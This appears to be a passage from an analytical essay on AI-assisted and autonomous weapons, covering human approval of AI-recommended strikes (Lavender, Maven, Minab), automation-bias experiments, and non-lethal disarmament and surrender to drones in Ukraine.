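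Sari points out that the operators could have made sure before launch that no civilians were in the zone, so that the drones would not need to tell soldiers from civilians. The drones would still have needed to recognise soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. If they couldn't, Sari thinks the attack broke the duty to verify targets, and may also have broken the ban on fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors even if nobody tried to surrender. Kokhanovskyy's remark, taken literally, suggests that the drones were not looking for signs of surrender.

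### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* investigation, reports that operators had sent the drone towards that station and that its software was to choose the exact target on the final approach. Its developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded before it reached the tanks.

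The evidence is better than for Bakhmut, though most of it comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that they found the drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and they carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The software was not encrypted, so the investigators could see stored terrain images and code that, they said, showed which kinds of object the drone would attack.

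The missing antennas show that nobody was steering, but a drone without them could still have been flying to fixed coordinates rather than choosing a target. The important evidence that the software selected targets is the code. Reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the *New York Times* article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. That drone was probably autonomous, but this claim relies more on the investigators' word than on anything outsiders have seen.

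As far as anyone knows, the drone failed in its flying, not in its recognition. If it had cleared the building and hit a propane tank, its software would have worked as intended, and the explosion might have killed more people. Fuel tanks are lawful targets if they supply an army and destroying them brings a definite military advantage, but software that recognises the shape of a tank cannot establish who buys the fuel. The drone's software also had no apparent way to weigh the lives of people nearby. Those judgments belonged to the people who chose a petrol station in a city and programmed the drone to look for propane tanks there, and more accurate recognition would not have corrected them.

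## Whether a human who approves a strike controls it

A person who has to approve each strike may know so little, or have so little time, that her approval changes almost nothing. She is then in the loop only on paper, and her approval can make software that mistakes civilians for fighters seem less dangerous while preventing few of its mistakes.

### What approval has to involve

A person who approves strikes has meaningful control over them only if she has information, time, an understanding of the machine and the power to refuse. An army can deny her any of these and still have her approve strikes.

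To control a strike, the person approving it needs information that shows whether the target is lawful, and some of that information has to come from outside the machine's recommendation. In 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. AI software from the Pentagon's Project Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed. As Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn*, the ground commander then called in an attack that killed two men. A third, named Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat says they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. The commander could know from the detection alone that a vehicle was there, but not who was in it.

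A reviewer needs time to check a target. In 20 seconds, she can read a name and glance at a picture, but she can't compare the picture with one from last year or phone somebody who knows the street.

She also has to understand when the machine is likely to fail. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Maven has probably improved since then, but a reviewer who had heard only the overall figure would have trusted the software far too much in fog.

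Finally, refusing has to be a realistic option. If an officer has to justify every rejection to her superiors but never an approval, she will probably approve doubtful targets.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado jet and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid and grew worse because the army habitually defaulted to the automatic settings. The failures involved the tracking software and the system that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy missiles.

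The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its Tornado inquiry identified several causes. The Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, were so broad that a jet descending towards its base could meet them. The jet's identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

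More conscientious operators might not have saved the Tornado. The crew had little information besides the machine's classification, and if it had been right, waiting could have killed them. Narrower criteria for classifying a target as a missile, or a rule to hold fire until a missile clearly threatened the battery, would probably have helped more than another person watching the same screen.

### Testing automation bias

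Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. It can make people act on wrong advice, or fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Simply telling operators to distrust their machines does not solve the problem, because they can also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice when there is good reason to follow it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

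Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to such advice with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. The experiment went as follows:

1. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by certain visible features. They practised on five pictures and found out after each one whether they were right.
2. They then identified ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features hidden.
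3. After most answers, they received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training, and varied at random whether the advice was correct.
4. Participants could keep their answer or change it.

They changed their answer 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people with some, and 16% for those with the most. People who got every practice picture wrong changed their answers over 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for people who got every one right.

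These figures measure how much people deferred to the advice, which is not quite the same as automation bias, because some of the advice was correct and changing an answer was sometimes right. The participants were also members of the public.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who had attended university and were no older than 25.

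| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

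The last two rows are encouraging. The cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, while the public almost ignored it. The cadets were also much better at the task, and the public barely beat guessing in practice. This gap in skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference in attention, because the estimates in the third row adjust for practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, but this figure is hard to interpret. For the cadets, it is a share of 516 rounds, about the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 44% ≈ 519). It therefore probably includes many rounds in which cadets had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

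Both experiments may underestimate automation bias in war. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a reviewer of AI-generated targets normally sees the AI's answer first. No commander was pressing them to find more targets. The advice was also often wrong, which gave them a reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Making a targeting system more accurate could therefore make its reviewers less likely to catch the mistakes it still makes.

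### Lavender

The best-known account of hurried approval is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call. It reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system, also called Lavender, to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants. Early in the war, the investigation reported, the army let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the intelligence behind them (reproduced in Longreads, 2024). One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to confirm that the target was male.

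According to Abraham, the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, because staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand. The 20-second check would have caught few of these errors, because confirming that a target is male exposes a mistake only when the system has picked a woman. The 10% figure leaves out relatives and neighbours who died when the army bombed the right man at home.

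The Israeli military denied that AI decides who is a target. It said its systems only assist analysts, who must independently verify that each target is lawful. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of decisions made in seconds were probably incorrect. Citing a later *Washington Post* article, they attribute the results to the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

Abraham relied on anonymous officers, and no outsider has seen the records that would settle the matter. But both accounts could be true, since the military's reply describes what analysts must do and his sources describe what they did. The human check would be no less important under the explanation that Kahn and colleagues prefer, because if commanders accept a lower level of confidence, more wrong names reach the person who approves them.

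### What a reviewer can catch

Suppose a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each target and so reviews 180 an hour. If 10% of the recommended targets are wrong, she sees 18 wrong ones an hour. If she catches a fifth of them, she stops three or four and approves about 14. Her review lowers the share of wrong targets from 10% of those recommended to about 8% of those approved.

An operator who spends *t* seconds on each target reviews 3,600 / *t* targets an hour. If a share *e* of the recommendations is wrong and she catches a share *c* of those, she approves (3,600 / *t*) × *e* × (1 − *c*) wrong targets an hour.

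Few people would keep up that pace for a whole shift. One of Abraham's sources spoke of dozens of targets a day. At 50 a day, with the same error and catch rates, a reviewer would approve four wrong targets a day.

An army that wants 180 decisions an hour must add reviewers to give each target more time. The catch rates in this table are invented to illustrate the stakes.

| Time per target | Share of wrong targets caught | Reviewers needed | Wrong targets approved per hour |
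|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | One fifth | 1 | 14.4 |
| 5 minutes | Half | 15 | 9 |
| 30 minutes | Four fifths | 90 | 3.6 |

Armies buy this software largely so that they don't need the 90 reviewers. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American unit using Maven before 2026 needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Some of the people no longer needed might have noticed mistakes.

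The calculation also supports those who would rather improve the machine than add reviewers. If its error rate fell from 10% to 2%, only 3.6 of the 180 recommendations would be wrong, so even someone who approved everything would do as well as the 90 careful reviewers. But somebody has to establish that the error rate is 2%, and keep checking it as the war changes. A machine that performs well in tests can still produce wrong targets if people give it old information.

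### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

The United States used the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines intelligence and helps plan strikes, on a much larger scale in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces used Maven to help them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

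A thousand strikes a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people worked at the same time and planners had selected some of the targets before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that reviewers have an "exceedingly small" window to make sure the targets are military, but he gave no figure.

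The war's most closely examined mistake happened on the first day, when two Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the town of Minab. Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182, most of them children. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, so nearly everything known about the cause comes from what officials told journalists.

They agree that the intelligence, which placed the school on a Revolutionary Guard naval base, was out of date. By the time of the strike, satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, and public information also showed a school there. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Kaine (2026) cites reports that an analyst questioned the target as early as 2019 but that the military kept revalidating it.

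The role of AI is less clear. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision, but officials have confirmed neither point. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Semafor's sources blame humans, not AI. Investigators who spoke to Bloomberg cited overreliance on AI, old satellite images and staff cuts, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). These accounts are compatible if people relied on software for checks that used to take analysts hours.

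The platform that the military used to develop targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays CNN's reporting. CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for the sake of "expediency". On this account, the software gave a correct warning and humans overruled it, so automation bias does not explain their decision.

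More time might not have helped the final reviewer much either, because she needed current information. The site had been on the list for years, and Semafor points out that a reviewer with the old information would have had little reason to doubt that it belonged there. The analyst who did have doubts apparently could not get the target removed.

The Pentagon had also cut back the staff whose job was to find such mistakes. A programme it launched in 2022 called for real-time maps of where civilians were and closer analysis of risks before attacks. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command, which runs the war in Iran, cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one. A map of civilian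 sites would have had a good chance of including the school, which was visible in public information, but nobody can be sure that a full team would have saved it.

### When human review works

Human review has caught errors, including in the two cases that critics cite most. An analyst reportedly saw the problem with the Minab target seven years before the strike. According to Abraham, Israeli staff found Lavender's 10% error rate by checking names by hand. In both cases, the reviewers seem to have questioned the recommendation itself, which an officer with 20 seconds per target could hardly do. But the school stayed on the target list anyway, and the Israeli army accepted the error rate.

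Research on automation bias leads to similar advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which the most effective designs made people engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. Adding simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations to the machine's recommendations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

To apply this, an army could have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's, as the participants in the experiments did. The software could be set to block a target until someone had opened a recent image of it. The alerts at Minab apparently did not work this way, since commanders could bypass them. An army could also slip targets it knows to be wrong into the reviewers' queue and count how many they approve. This would provide real catch rates to replace the invented ones in the table.

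These measures take time, so they suit attacks on buildings much better than missile defence, where most of the checking has to happen before the battle.

Reviewers can also learn from their mistakes, but only if someone finds out what happened after a strike. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", not in whether a human or a machine decides. CNN's Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that after Minab, the military did not order the full intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy strike. An American official replied that an independent investigation had replaced it. But Cohen's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, so commanders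 still launching strikes could not use it.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This could help if the software compares new satellite images with old ones and a commander cannot dismiss the result without looking at it. If the software relies on the same old database as the program it checks, it will make the same mistake about the next school, and the person approving the strike will have even less reason to doubt the target.

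## Whether non-lethal means can disarm an armed force

Recognition errors and hurried approvals would matter less if machines disarmed people instead of killing them. If a machine mistook a farmer for a fighter and heated his skin for two seconds, he would be frightened and angry but alive. This proposal to stop targeting people requires a way to disable weapons without killing their users. Such methods exist for drones, boats and some heavy weapons, but so far soldiers with rifles have mostly been disarmed by the threat of killing them.

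### Separating a weapon from its user

Some weapons are easier than others to destroy without killing the people who use them. The difficulty depends mostly on where those people are and how fast they can get away.

An uncrewed rocket launcher is the easiest weapon to destroy without killing anyone, because its operators fire it remotely. Soldiers still have to reload it, though, and its rockets may explode, so the attacker should check whether anyone is nearby. A parked howitzer is a little harder. Its crew may shelter some distance away, and an attacker who sees them in their dugout can destroy the gun without killing them. But waiting for the crew to take shelter gives them time to fire the gun at someone.

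An attacker cannot reliably disable a tank without harming the crew inside. A shot at its tracks or barrel can disable it, but many Soviet-designed tanks store ammunition in a ring under the turret, so a shot that gets through the armour can set off the ammunition and kill all three crew members. The crew of a disabled tank also have to climb out into the open. If they expect a second drone to attack them there, they have good reason to stay inside and keep fighting.

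A machine cannot reliably shoot a rifle out of the hands of a man who is holding it to his chest. It has to persuade, hurt or frighten him into letting go of the rifle or walking away from it. Even if he gives up the rifle, he may still have grenades and a radio.

Warnings make it easier to destroy any of these weapons without harming people, but the attacker loses surprise. A minute's warning gives a tank crew time to climb out, but also time to drive away or shoot. Warnings therefore suit weapons that cannot move or fire back quickly, such as a gun without its crew or a tank that has already lost a track.

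### Heat, noise, light and electricity

Non-lethal weapons are meant to incapacitate or repel people with a low risk of death. American policy expressly does not require the risk to be zero. The ranges in this table are approximate and vary by model.

| Means | How it works | Range | What defeats it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat beam | Millimetre waves heat the skin until the person moves | Hundreds of metres | Solid cover, metal shields; heavy rain weakens it | Thousands of tests on volunteers, no known use in combat |
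| Loud-hailer | Projects speech or a piercing tone in a narrow beam | Hundreds of metres, more for the largest | Battle noise, ear protection, the wrong language | Ships use it to warn off small boats |
| Dazzling laser | Glare hides what is behind it | Hundreds of metres, further at night | Filters, looking away | American troops used it at checkpoints in Iraq; accidents injured some of their own eyes |
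| Net | Tangles limbs, wheels or propellers | Usually tens of metres | Distance, a blade | Useful against small drones and boats, little used against soldiers |
| Electric shock | Two darts carry a current that makes muscles contract | About 5 to 14 metres | Thick clothing, body armour, one dart missing | Common in policing, with some deaths |
| Chemical agents | Tear gas irritates the eyes and airways; sedatives cause unconsciousness | Depends on the wind and the delivery | Gas masks | Prohibited in war |
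| Microwaves and jamming | Microwaves disrupt or damage circuits; jamming drowns out radio signals | Often a kilometre or less for microwaves, many kilometres for jamming | Shielding; against jamming, a fibre-optic cable or autonomous flight | Jamming is routine in Ukraine |

The heat beam that Canning suggested for driving soldiers away from their weapons is called the Active Denial System. According to the U.S. Air Force's *High-Power Microwaves*, the energy reaches about 1/64 of an inch into the skin, and the heat becomes intolerable within seconds. The heat stops when the person leaves the beam or the operator turns it off. Stephanie Miller of the Air Force Research Laboratory says in DVIDS's *DOD Demonstrates Nonlethal, Directed-energy Prototypes* that her laboratory measured how much energy makes people run away, how much makes them blink, and how much causes a blister or eye irritation.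 The safety margin is the gap between the energy that makes people run away and the energy that injures them. In a review that the Pentagon's Joint Intermediate Force Capabilities Office published, an expert panel agreed that the laboratory had determined this margin for both skin and eyes.

That is good evidence about healthy volunteers who are free to move, but a soldier with a broken leg, or one stuck in a collapsed trench, cannot step out of the beam. An operator might notice this and switch the beam off. A machine working alone would have to distinguish someone who refuses to leave from someone who can't, which is much like having to recognise surrender.

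The beam also moves people without disarming them. A soldier can keep his rifle while he runs from the heat or shelters from it behind a wall. The truck that carries the system would be an easy target near a front like Ukraine's, where small drones attack vehicles much further from the front than the beam could reach. The US Army took one of these systems to Afghanistan in 2010 and brought it home without using it. Physicians for Human Rights' *Health Impacts of Crowd-Control Weapons* notes that no one had used such devices on protesters either, although companies were marketing them to police.

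Electric shocks come closer to disarming someone because they make him lose control of his muscles. But an attacker has to get within a few metres, and the shock may make a finger already on the trigger contract. By 2017, Reuters had counted more than 1,000 deaths in the United States after police used stun guns. Coroners and medical examiners had cited the weapon as a cause or contributing factor in over 150 of them, a small share of all uses.

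Microwaves and jamming act on the weapon rather than the person using it. In a demonstration in August 2025, the American company Epirus brought down 49 drones at once with a microwave weapon. The drones had no pilots on board, so nobody had to surrender or put down a weapon. Neither method works on a rifle, which has no circuits, and jamming gives the enemy a reason to build drones that choose their own targets.

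Most of the other devices in the table act on a person. A machine that aims a heat beam at a soldier without human input has selected a human target, even if the purpose is only to disarm him. The American exemption for non-lethal force wouldn't cover this, because it is limited to force against objects. The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people also seems to apply. So Canning's machine might need a human operator earlier than he planned, when it first uses pain.

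### How a sedative killed hostages in Moscow

On 23 October 2002, about 40 armed Chechens took some 900 people hostage in a Moscow theatre and threatened to blow it up. Three days later, Russian security forces released a sedative aerosol through the ventilation system and stormed the building. They killed all the hostage-takers, reportedly shooting many while they were unconscious. At least 125 hostages died, about 14% of the total, nearly all of them from the gas.

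Chemists at Porton Down, a British government laboratory, later found traces of two powerful opioids, carfentanil and remifentanil, on survivors' clothing. Opioids cause unconsciousness but also slow breathing, and a large enough dose stops it. An unconscious person lying on his back can also choke on vomit or his own tongue. In an operating theatre, an anaesthetist adjusts the dose to the patient, keeps the airway open and can take over the breathing, which nobody could do for 900 people at once.

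The basic problem is the dose. Suppose one unit of a drug knocks out an adult and five units kill. If people near the vents inhale ten times as much as people in the far corner, any release strong enough to knock out a gunman in the corner will kill the people near the vents. A drug with a wider gap between the two doses would help, but both doses also vary with a person's size, age and health, and these hostages had spent three days with little food or water.

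In 2011, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Russia could use the gas, given the danger of a mass killing, but found that it had violated the right to life by planning the rescue badly, with too little medical equipment on site and poor coordination between the services. Better care might have saved many of the dead, but a drone that filled a bunker with the same gas would have no doctors with it to provide that care.

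### What the law allows

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 prohibits armies from using toxic chemicals as weapons, including those that only incapacitate people temporarily. It also bans riot-control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare, though police may use them. One reason for this ban is that troops under attack can't easily tell tear gas from nerve gas and might respond in kind. Another is that armies have used tear gas to help them kill. American forces in Vietnam used it to drive people out of bunkers and tunnels and into the open. In November 2024, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons reported finding the tear gas CS in samples from a Ukrainian trench, and Ukraine accuses Russia of using it to force soldiers out of cover.

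For years, governments disagreed about whether police could use sedatives like the one in Moscow. In December 2021, the convention's members decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that spraying such chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement. The United States claims a right for its soldiers to use tear gas in some defensive situations, such as a riot by prisoners of war. Neither position would allow a machine to use gas to disarm an enemy soldier in battle.

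A 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons bans lasers designed specifically to blind people permanently. Dazzlers are legal because their effect is supposed to be temporary, but armies must take all feasible precautions against permanent blindness. A beam that dazzles a driver at 200 metres may injure his eyes at 10 metres. A machine using a dazzler would need to measure distance reliably and switch off if someone stepped in front of it.

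Armies may not attack civilians with non-lethal weapons either. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, with no exception for weapons that rarely kill. A spoken warning is not an attack, but a heat beam that causes intolerable pain probably is one if soldiers use it as part of the fighting. Guards who stop a speeding car at a checkpoint are doing something closer to police work, where the rules allow some force against a civilian who seems to be a threat. The line between the two is open to argument, but a commander may not use the beam on a whole crowd to see who runs and who reaches for a gun. This limit matters because such a test would help a machine that is poor at telling fighters from civilians.

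### How soldiers have surrendered to machines in Ukraine

In late 2022, Ukraine's army published instructions for surrendering to a drone. Under these instructions, which Schneier (2022) recounts in *How to Surrender to a Drone*, a Russian soldier should make eye contact with the drone and raise his arms. The drone then moves up and down and flies off at walking pace towards Ukrainian troops. If its battery runs low, the soldier should stay where he is and wait for another one. According to Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute (2023), in *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, Ukraine also flew drones with loudspeakers that played a recorded invitation to surrender, and soldiers who wanted to accept could call a hotline.

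In practice, surrenders have been less orderly. In May 2023, a Russian soldier in a trench in Bakhmut ran from Ukrainian drones, then threw down his weapon and gestured to one of them. Its pilot dropped a note telling him to follow the drone. He walked to a Ukrainian position, dodging a mortar shell on the way, and took off his helmet and armour. Soldiers then drove him to a detention facility. The unit's commander told McCluskey, Dean and Voitovych that a drone with explosives had been ready to kill him (*Ukrainians were ‘ready to eliminate’ Russian soldier before dramatic surrender, commander says*). The pilot reportedly said, "I still felt sorry for him". While watching through a camera, the pilot showed the kind of mercy that the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus wants to keep possible.

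Explosives played an even larger part in July 2025, when the 3rd Assault Brigade attacked a fortified position in the Kharkiv region that had withstood two earlier assaults by other units. Aerial drones and ground robots carrying anti-tank mines struck it first. As another robot approached a ruined dugout, the Russians inside used a cardboard sign to say they wanted to surrender. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* (2025) reports that aerial drones led the two survivors to Ukrainian lines. Infantry entered only after the surrender, according to Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*.

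In January 2026, three Russians took off their gear one by one and lay down beside an armed ground robot, Droid TW-7.62. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* (2026) calls the robot autonomous but also mentions remote supervision, and Litnarovych, writing for UNITED24 Media, describes it as remotely operated. Its software can find, lock onto and follow a target, but the manufacturer's footage doesn't show how much the software did during the capture. An operator most likely watched the three men and decided not to shoot.

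In the other cases, too, people appear to have controlled the machines. These reports show that soldiers at a safe distance can negotiate a surrender through a drone, with only a note, a loudspeaker or a raised hand. None describes a machine that recognised a surrender and held fire by itself, so they are not evidence that autonomous weapons can do this.

### How far the threat of death did the work

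Most of these soldiers gave up after an attack or in expectation of one. Near Pokrovsk in July 2026, Ukrainian forces shelled a Russian position with mortars, then used a large quadcopter to order the men in it to lay down their weapons. 24 Канал reports that three of them did, in an operation that took two days. The prisoners said they had sometimes gone five days without water.

Persistence or persuasion played a larger part in some cases. In an October 2024 video that Kyiv Post could not verify, a Russian soldier threw pieces of metal from a wrecked vehicle at a drone before he gave up and walked towards Ukrainian positions. Khomenko (2026) reports in *Ukrainian Drone Units Forced Over 100 Russian Soldiers to Surrender This Winter* that, in another case, a drone broadcast a warning and two captured soldiers persuaded three others hiding nearby to join them. But these men also knew that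 Ukrainian drones usually attack the soldiers they find. Nobody has tested whether they would have obeyed a loudspeaker on an unarmed drone, and probably few would have.

The largest surrender came during Operation Vivaldi, in which Ukraine captured more than 250 Russians. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) reports that operators in command centres controlled the robots that attacked from behind Russian lines. But it is hard to credit the robots with much of the result. The Ukrainian corps's chief of staff said in NV's *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water* (2026) that the Russians were completely surrounded and exhausted, and that whole units surrendered with their officers. *Armored assaults aren't dead* (Axe, 2026) emphasises that although robots cleared mines and blew up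 bunkers, soldiers had to ride in and hold the ground.

Surrender also remained much less common than death or injury. Over the first three phases of the operation, Ukraine's presidential office counted more than 5,000 Russians killed or wounded and 250 captured, or about twenty casualties for every prisoner. Ukraine's defence minister said that more than 100 Russians surrendered to drone units during the winter of 2026, which is little more than one a day along the entire front.

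These figures and most of the videos come from one side in the war. Russia publishes similar stories, such as RIA Novosti's report in June 2026 that a Russian drone had guided a Ukrainian soldier to Russian positions. Armies have good reason to publish surrenders that their pilots accepted, but not those that the pilots ignored. The cases show that a soldier can surrender to a drone, but not that he has a good chance of surviving if he tries.

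### Who looks after the prisoners

Once a soldier drops his rifle and stands up, his own side may shoot him. In January 2026, four Russians left a dugout on orders from a loudspeaker on a Ukrainian drone, and a Russian drone struck them on the way. Two survived, according to ArmyInform's *Our drone took prisoners* (2026). In February, UNITED24 Media reported a similar attack near Chasiv Yar on two soldiers walking with their hands raised under drone escort. Ukrainian sources accuse Russia of deliberately killing its own men, and they have an interest in doing so, but a soldier who surrenders in the open is in danger regardless of which side fires.

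This creates a problem for any machine that guards prisoners. Jasutis and his co-authors imagine 40 soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are approaching slowly when 20 of them start to run. They acknowledge that the runners may be planning an attack or fleeing their own army's fire, but conclude that it is permissible to attack them. Given what has happened in Ukraine, a machine that acted on this conclusion might kill the people who had most reason to run. A robot can more safely wait a few extra seconds than a soldier can, and its designers should probably make it do so.

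Captors still have much to do after a prisoner arrives safely. US Marines learn a six-step routine for new prisoners: search, tag, report, evacuate, segregate and safeguard. Machines can help with the reporting and the evacuation. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian soldiers evacuate Russian POW using ground robot* (2026) describes how Ukrainian special forces used a ground robot in January 2026 to move a captured Russian from their positions to colleagues further back. But people had captured him and then received him, and near Pokrovsk it was soldiers who bandaged the three prisoners and gave them water.

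Prisoners of war have a right to food, water, shelter and medical care, and their captors must move them out of danger as soon as they can. Captors must also protect prisoners from public curiosity, a duty that is hard to reconcile with publishing videos of recognisable men on their knees. A robot that accepts a surrender far behind enemy lines can provide almost none of this care and protection, and its battery will probably run out before anyone arrives.

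Under the law of armed conflict, a unit that can't escort its prisoners to safety must release them unharmed, even if they may rejoin the enemy. Jasutis and colleagues apply this rule to a platoon that needs its four guards back in the trenches when an attack begins. They also reject the American military manual's view that a surrender counts only if the other side can feasibly accept it. In their reading, a soldier is protected from the moment he clearly expresses his intention to surrender, whether or not anyone can take him prisoner. A machine can therefore lawfully break a soldier's rifle and leave without capturing him.

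Human captors are not always safer for prisoners than remotely operated machines. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined drone footage from 25 February 2024 in which at least seven Ukrainian soldiers left a dugout, removed their body armour and lay face down. Three Russian soldiers then shot at them. A remote operator has less to fear from his prisoners and leaves a recording, but he can still commit the same crime by pressing a button.

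### Soldiers who come back and surrenders that are false

A soldier who is disarmed but not captured may have another weapon the next day. If machines disarm *r* soldiers a day and each takes *d* days to rearm and return, about *r* × *d* soldiers are out of the fight at any time. With ten a day and two days each, that is about 20 soldiers, however long the campaign lasts. If an army instead captured ten soldiers a day and held them, it would have 300 prisoners after a month.

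Disarming infantry without capturing them is therefore of little military use, except when they can't get new weapons or when a few hours are enough, for example to let a convoy pass. It is much more useful against tanks and heavy guns, because *d* may be weeks or months. Capture is also attractive in Ukraine because both sides exchange prisoners. Ukraine's defence minister described each captured Russian as an opportunity to bring a Ukrainian home. This gives commanders a reason to spare people, but it would not apply in a war without exchanges.

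False surrenders are more dangerous to people than to machines. Jasutis and colleagues describe Iraqis who pretended to surrender in 2003 and then opened fire on US Marines, and Islamic State fighters who pretended to surrender in Mosul in 2017 to carry out suicide attacks. In 2001, the head of Sri Lanka's army said that few of his soldiers would risk taking a Tamil Tiger prisoner because the Tigers used surrender as a trick so often. Such tricks mostly harm people who later surrender honestly.

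Robots could reduce the risk of taking prisoners. If a prisoner has a hidden grenade, it is better that he uses it on a machine than on a soldier. An operator can order him to strip off his gear and lie down before any soldier comes near, as the three Russians did beside the Droid. This lets an army accept doubtful surrenders it would otherwise refuse. Someone still has to search the man at the end, so some risk remains. Keeping soldiers within reach would also discourage enemies from faking a surrender until the machine leaves.

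Non-lethal force can also make killing easier. A heat beam could drive a soldier out of a trench and into machine-gun fire, just as tear gas has done. The law protects a soldier who has been knocked unconscious, and shooting him is a crime. But a soldier who is running from the heat or has been dazzled by a laser is still a lawful target unless he surrenders, and no general rule stops an army from hurting him this way and then killing him. Soldiers who expected this would soon learn to stay in the trench, so a commander who wants to disarm them would have to order his troops to hold their fire long enough for people to leave their weapons and move away.

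A force that considers a non-lethal weapon harmless may use it on people it would never have shot, such as villagers who are slow to leave a road. More people might then be hurt even as fewer are killed. Recording every use would help investigators detect this, if someone outside the unit reviews the recordings.

### Where disarming looks workable

Disarming already works against drones and other uncrewed weapons, which jamming, microwaves and nets can disable. It also looks workable against parked guns, launchers and immobile tanks, if the attacker can see whether people are nearby and is willing to let the crew leave.

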